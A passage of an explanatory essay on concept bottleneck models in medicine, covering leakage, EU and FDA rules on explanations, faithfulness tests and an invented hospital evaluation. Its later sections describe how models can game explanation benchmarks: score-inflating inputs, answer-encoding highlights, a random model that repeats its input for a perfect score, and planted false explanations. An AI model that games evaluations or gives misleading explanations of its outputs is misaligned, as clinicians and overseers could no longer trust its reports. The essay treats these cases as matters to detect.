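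*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a design that comes closer. In ten cases, the researchers kept the model's recommended insulin dose but replaced its explanation with a false one, made by shuffling the contributions among the features. The clinicians then chose a dose without knowing about the swap. This separates the effect of the explanation from that of the recommended dose. However, experts had checked that the false explanations did not match any plausible clinical situation, even a rare one, so the false explanations should have been easier to recognise than leakage.

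As a direct test, researchers could show users the two models of coloured 3D shapes from Parisini and colleagues and see whether anyone found the difference. The models looked equally perfect until correction revealed that one was leaky. Ordinary use would give no clue, because users would probably see no point in entering a value that the screen already shows as correct, and the usual blue and grey boxes might not even let them.

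### What the EU requires

Regulators could demand tests that users can't perform. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that covers many uses in medicine, policing and employment. In the Act's original 2024 text, three articles concern explanations:

| Article | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Providers must make the system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include its tested accuracy and, where applicable, its ability to supply information that helps to explain its output. |
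| 14, human oversight | The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. |
| 86, right to explanation | A person whom certain decisions significantly affect can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. |

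Articles 13 and 14 arguably rule out misleading explanations. If a concept score contains hidden information about metastasis, a doctor who reads it as tumour grade is not interpreting the output correctly. But neither article sets a test for whether an explanation is misleading. Article 13 requires providers to report accuracy with metrics but lets them describe the system's explanations without measuring whether they are faithful. Article 86 likewise requires an explanation but no evidence that it matches what the model did.

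Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, there are now two starting dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include emergency patient triage and tools that help police to estimate the risk of reoffending.
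- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a law firm's briefing, places most AI medical devices in this group.

The distinction matters for patients because Article 86 covers only uses listed in Annex III. If a concept model graded a patient's knee X-ray, the patient would therefore usually have no right to an explanation under that article, but they might if a triage system put them at the back of the queue.

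The rules for medical devices could become weaker still. A December 2025 proposal, described in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, would exempt AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, though the European Commission could later reinstate some of those requirements. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects the revision of medical-device law to settle how that law and the Act fit together.

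Technical standards could supply the missing measurement. Under the Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament reports that by late October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the others. So no harmonised standard yet specifies how a provider can show that an explanation is faithful.

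### What the FDA means by independent review

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device can depend partly on how well it explains its recommendations. Decision-support software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them. The fourth criterion requires that the software be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement.

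Most of the models in the medical tests above would fail the first criterion, which excludes software that analyses medical images. In one of the FDA's examples, software takes a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for this software, provided that only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If the software also generates the findings from the image, it remains a regulated device. The first program is like the task head of a concept bottleneck model, and the second is like the task head and concept encoder together. Displaying the concepts therefore doesn't exempt an X-ray model from regulation.

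The fourth criterion matters more for models that use ordinary patient data, such as an additive model that estimates heart risk from weight, smoking and blood pressure. For these, the FDA recommends that developers:

- state the purpose, the intended users and the intended patients
- identify the inputs and explain why they are relevant
- describe in plain language how the algorithm works in general, what data it relies on and how well it did in clinical studies
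- show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

The guidance adds that professionals will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because a professional would not have time for a review.

These recommendations are not binding, and nearly all of them concern information that the developer should supply. The clinical studies are meant to validate the algorithm and its recommendations, not its explanations. The agency also seems to expect less detail now. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, an insurer's commentary, the agency asked for a detailed description of the algorithm's logic in its 2022 guidance but now accepts a description of the developer's general approach.

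The guidance says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion. At an industry briefing in March, published as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), someone asked what evidence would be suitable. An official replied that the agency had no specific recommendations but might ask for information about usability testing if it had doubts about a product. Such a test could show that clinicians understand the displayed reasons, but a leaky model might pass it easily because its reasons are just as easy to read as those of a model without leakage.

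The official also said that software based on a large language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. But an explanation can be easy to review and still leave out what mattered most, as Puli and colleagues found with Llama 3's word lists.

### A checklist that asks for numbers

Some guidelines go further than the law and ask for measurements. The *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* covers explanations in clinical decision support. Its troubleshooting item asks developers to compare how often each feature appears among the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions. This can reveal a pattern in a model's mistakes, but it assumes that the explanations are accurate. For the biopsy model, tumour grade might often appear as a main contributor, while metastasis would never appear because it isn't one of the concepts.

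Another item suggests looking for bias by checking whether features such as race or gender have disproportionately high importance, and by measuring how fairly the model treats different groups. The importance check depends on the explanation being true, so a developer who planted false explanations, as Azzolin, Teso and colleagues did in graph networks, could pass it. The fairness measures don't have this weakness because they compare outcomes.

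## What should be checked before such a model is used?

Before a hospital can test whether a model is transparent, it needs a definition of transparency that a model can fail.

### What would count as transparent

Merry and colleagues call a claim about a model verifiable if the intended audience accepts some way of checking it as adequate. They made and checked such claims for every part of PREDICT, a formula that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. PREDICT has 12 predictors, such as age and smoking, and three interaction terms. For age, they claim that each additional year raises the risk by about 7 to 8%, and they cite the coefficient in the formula as evidence. Four more claims describe how predictors combine within groups such as demographics, and a final one describes how the groups combine.

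Explaining how a model's parts combine can be the hardest part. Each coefficient in a linear formula with 10,000 features is easy to explain, but knowing that all 10,000 terms are added together wouldn't help most people understand a patient's score. In a dense neural network, it is hard even to find the parts that can be explained. A network with only 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets of connections, and its structure doesn't show which ones do something a person could describe.

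The concept encoder of an X-ray model is far larger than that, so a CBM as a whole can't realistically meet this standard. Merry and colleagues present their criterion as sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that a model is unexplainable. Letting the audience choose the evidence is also risky, because some radiologists might accept a plausible heat map. A hospital should therefore decide which tests it will accept before anyone shows it an explanation.

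*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper by the company Guide Labs, sets a narrower standard that a CBM could meet. It applies only to the specific explanations a model offers, not to every neuron, and it has five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | For a score labelled "bone spur" |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The explained variable is part of the computation | The head computes the grade from this score |
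| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change, within a stated tolerance | Raising the score changes the grade by the predicted amount |
| Validity | Training covered the kind of change that the test makes | The tester enters only values that the head met in training |
| Interpretation | The name accurately describes what the variable encodes | The score represents bone spurs and nothing else |
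| Coverage | The explained variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest | The named findings account for, say, 90% of the grade |

Nativeness, agreement and validity make up causal faithfulness, meaning the explanation is right about what the variable does. Interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness, meaning the human description is accurate and covers enough of the prediction.

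A leaky model can be causally faithful. In the paper's example, a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender. The variable's stated contribution is correct, but part of that contribution comes from gender, which the label omits. In a model that adds up the contributions of its concepts, the stated contributions can match the actual ones exactly, so a developer could truthfully report a perfect faithfulness result for a model with severe leakage.

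The condition on coverage requires developers to report the remainder, the part of a prediction that the explanation doesn't account for. This makes it harder to present a few minor concepts as the whole explanation, but the figure depends on what counts as explained. Guide Labs' language model, Steerling-8B, has both named concepts and "unknown" concepts that it learns without labels, and the company's coverage measure adds the two together. If named concepts contributed 2 units to a prediction, unknown concepts 7 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 90%, although only 20% came from named concepts. A hospital should ask for the named share separately. Even a remainder of zero is no evidence against leakage, because in an ordinary CBM everything reaches the head through the named scores, so there is no remainder however much those scores leak.

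### Building the model in a sensible order

Parisini and colleagues turn their findings on leakage into a sequence of design steps:

1. **Test the concept list.** Train several heads on the true concept values, starting with a linear one. It also helps to train an ordinary network on the images, to see how accurate a model could be without concepts.
2. **Find out why a head does badly.** If a more complex head does much better than the linear one, the linear head is too simple. If no head does well and nobody can supply the missing concepts, abandon the concept approach for this dataset.
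3. **Choose an encoding with no more room than the concept needs.** Yes-or-no concepts call for hard or soft scores. Logits may suit a concept that is itself a continuous quantity, such as size. A vector is usually too much for either.
4. **Tune the concept supervision.** For soft scores, use the leakage scores CTL and ICL to choose λ.
5. **Measure the leakage that remains** and decide whether the intended use can tolerate it.

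The most contentious step is abandoning the approach. Espinosa Zarlenga would rather keep some leakage than lose accuracy. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that a side channel could supply the missing information, but note that there is still no general way to interpret unnamed concepts and include them safely in high-risk settings.

Their last step is more lenient. They found leakage hard to avoid in soft models, and suggest that it may be acceptable when λ is fairly high, since the model may then rely on it only slightly. A hospital can check this by rounding the model's scores to yes or no and counting how many answers change.

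### Practising on tasks with known answers

When a concept model does badly on hospital data, the cause could be the design, the labels or a missing concept, and nobody knows the true rule that links the findings to the disease. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using artificial data whose rule the researchers wrote. In one task, a model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types, "Glorps" and "Drents", using physical features such as the shape of their feet.

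One experiment simulated annotators who draw up the concept list from a limited sample. The robots' feet come in ten shapes, five pointed and five flat, but only six appeared in the training data. The annotators' list therefore had a separate concept for each of those six shapes, instead of a single concept for "pointed or flat". With the correct list, a CBM reached 92% accuracy once every concept was right, compared with 88% for a black box. With the annotators' list, it reached only 86%, because 40% of the test robots had unfamiliar feet. The corrected model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. A hospital could have the same problem if its concepts described only the forms of a disease seen in its own patients.

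Another experiment shows that a harmful change can pass an ordinary accuracy check. The CBM could not detect whether a robot had knees, so the researchers added a plausible-looking constraint that stopped the head from using that concept. Accuracy before correction went up. But knees were the concept users most needed to correct, and correcting every concept now raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points instead of about 8.

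The benchmark also compared corrections from a simulated expert and a language model, which each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's corrections gave the CBM 42% of the benefit of perfect ones, but the language model's gave it only 11%, because its mistakes were concentrated on knees. A hospital that tests corrections with perfect values may therefore overestimate their benefit, and it couldn't predict that benefit from its clinicians' average accuracy alone.

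The researchers intend the benchmark to diagnose designs rather than rank them, and they expect a result to carry over to a real task only when the same cause is present there. A hospital could use such results to reject a design or plan its own tests, but it would still have to test the model it wants to buy.

### An invented example

Suppose a company offers a hospital a model that detects heart failure on chest X-rays. (The model and the numbers are invented.) The model predicts five yes-or-no findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and passes a soft score for each to a linear head. The company claims that "the concepts explain the decision", that "corrections are safe" and that "the concept means what it says". The hospital has 2,000 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, and its radiologists have recorded the true findings for each.

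Five yes-or-no findings have 32 possible combinations. For each combination, the hospital looks up whether most patients with it had heart failure. Predicting the majority outcome each time is the most accurate rule that uses only the true findings, and it is right for 82% of the X-rays, while the model is right for 90%. At least 8 percentage points of the model's accuracy must come from information that the true findings don't contain, so the hospital can't claim that the concepts explain the decision.

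Given the same two numbers, we can't claim that corrections are safe. Once a user has corrected all five findings, the head has only their true values to work with, so it can't be right more than 82% of the time, and accuracy must drop by at least 8 points. In the hospital's test, it falls to 80%. Yet a linear head trained on the true findings reaches only 81%, so the correction score from Parisini and colleagues is just 0.01. That score ignores the model's accuracy before correction, so it can look excellent even when corrections make the model much less accurate.

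The company responds by adding three findings, switching to hard concepts and training the two parts independently:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 5, soft | 8, hard |
| Best accuracy from the true findings | 82% | 89% |
| Accuracy before correction | 90% | 86% |
| Accuracy with every finding corrected | 80% | 89% |

The revised head receives only eight yes-or-no findings, so they determine its answer even when they are wrong. The findings can therefore be said to explain the model's decision, but not the patient's illness.

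Corrections need another test, because there are 254 ways to correct some of the eight findings but not all. The hospital tries every one. Most of them help, but correcting only "fluid around the lungs" fixes 20 wrong diagnoses and makes 50 right ones wrong, so corrections can't be called safe. The company could change the screen to make users check a related finding at the same time, and the hospital could then test that version.

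The hospital edits some images to test whether the model's "enlarged heart" label reflects the size of the heart. Images from portable X-ray machines, which staff use for patients too ill to leave the ward, carry a small printed mark. When the hospital erases the mark from 400 of these images, the model changes its answer about the heart in 60 cases, although the heart looks the same. Erasing a blank patch of the same size changes only 3 answers, so the editing itself is not the cause. The model has partly learned to use the mark as a sign of an enlarged heart. The hospital therefore can't claim that the label reflects only the heart's size, even if the model's answers about the heart are 95% accurate and its leakage score is zero. If erasing the mark had changed few answers, the result would have been less conclusive, because the hospital can only erase marks that it has thought of.

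### Is proof that patients do better enough?

The first version gave the right diagnosis for 80 more patients than the revised one, so a hospital might reasonably want to use the first version and ignore its explanation. The philosopher Alex John London similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that showing a system to be accurate can matter more than explaining it. Doctors have long used drugs such as aspirin without knowing how they worked. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also recommend thorough validation over reliance on current explanation methods, although they mainly criticize post-hoc explanations.

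They are right that transparency can't replace clinical testing, since even a fully explained model can be wrong about patients. If the hospital switched off editing and nobody presented the findings as the model's reasons, the hospital could still consider the first version despite the failed tests. Its decision would then depend mainly on how well the model worked for patients.

The comparison with aspirin doesn't hold for a model that clinicians can edit. Nobody adjusts one step of aspirin's mechanism during treatment, but correcting a finding can make the model give an answer that was never tested in a trial of the uncorrected model. In the invented example, such a trial would have measured 90% accuracy, while clinicians who carefully corrected every finding would have got 80%. A trial of an editable model should include corrections, but it would cover only those that clinicians happened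 to make, so it could easily miss a rare harmful one. Testing every combination of corrections on stored images is much cheaper than a trial, so it makes sense to do that first.

Clinicians may also use the displayed reasons to make decisions that the trial doesn't measure, such as which scan to order next. A model that improves diagnoses on average can therefore still mislead a doctor about what to do for a particular patient.

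### Can a model pass the tests without being transparent?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is a problem for tests of explanations that highlight words in a text. One common test removes the highlighted words, another keeps only those words, and both measure how the model's prediction changes. A model can behave differently on these altered texts because they look unlike ordinary text. The researchers used this to greatly raise a model's scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. They also inflated scores on EVAL-X by using highlights that encode the answer, although EVAL-X was designed to detect such highlights.

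*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a simple way to cheat one test of model explanations. The test inserts words into a text and checks whether the model's explanation mentions them when they affect its prediction. A model that guesses at random and repeats the whole text as its explanation gets a perfect score.

Labels for concepts that a model has discovered by itself have a related weakness. A vague label such as "noun phrases" can be accurate for many different patterns in a network, so a high accuracy score doesn't show that the label identifies any one of them. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports a collision rate of 82.1% for expert-written labels, where a collision means that one label fits several patterns. According to the paper, automatic labelling should do at least as badly because it selects labels for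 their accuracy scores, but the paper does not test this.

For concept models, the clearest example is the penalty on harmful corrections, which lowered harm mostly by making models respond less to corrections. Lai and colleagues also trained models to directly minimise the loss after partial corrections. This never reduced the harm score, but it improved the corrected predictions slightly, by 0.005 to 0.007 nats. A hospital that compared the two training methods only on harm would have chosen the one with worse corrected predictions.

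Using several measures makes an evaluation harder to game, since a trick that works on one will often fail on another. *CBM-Bench* concludes that no single metric is sufficient and recommends reading its results as a profile of strengths and weaknesses. It also advises anyone who combines the scores to fix the weights before the evaluation. Lai and colleagues decided in advance that differences within 0.0005 nats would count as equivalent. Setting such rules beforehand stops evaluators from later picking the measure that makes a model look best, but it doesn't stop a developer who knows the rules from training a model to satisfy them.

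A hospital can also check what score a useless model would get. Lai and colleagues did something similar for the harm score when they weakened a model's response to every correction. The check is useful for other measures too, because a model that ignores its concepts can have almost no leakage, and one that highlights the entire input can pass a test of whether the highlights are sufficient. If a useless model does well on a measure, the hospital needs a second measure on which that model does badly.

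Keeping the measures secret would make them harder to game, but *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that outsiders can't properly understand a system without knowing its metrics. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the measures and pass marks but keep the test images and exact edits private. The developer would then know what the hospital was looking for but couldn't train on the test itself.

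Some engineers would rather check records than scores. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) think interpretability can't be measured directly, so they propose checking that developers have saved the data, processing steps and other details needed to interpret the model. In one example, they used such records to rebuild a simple linear regression in a spreadsheet. This works well for a regression with one input, because the formula is the whole model. But a CBM could have equally complete records and still be leaky. A hospital could still use the records to find out whether the encoder and head were trained jointly and what value of λ the developer used, and could then repeat the developer's tests on its own patients.
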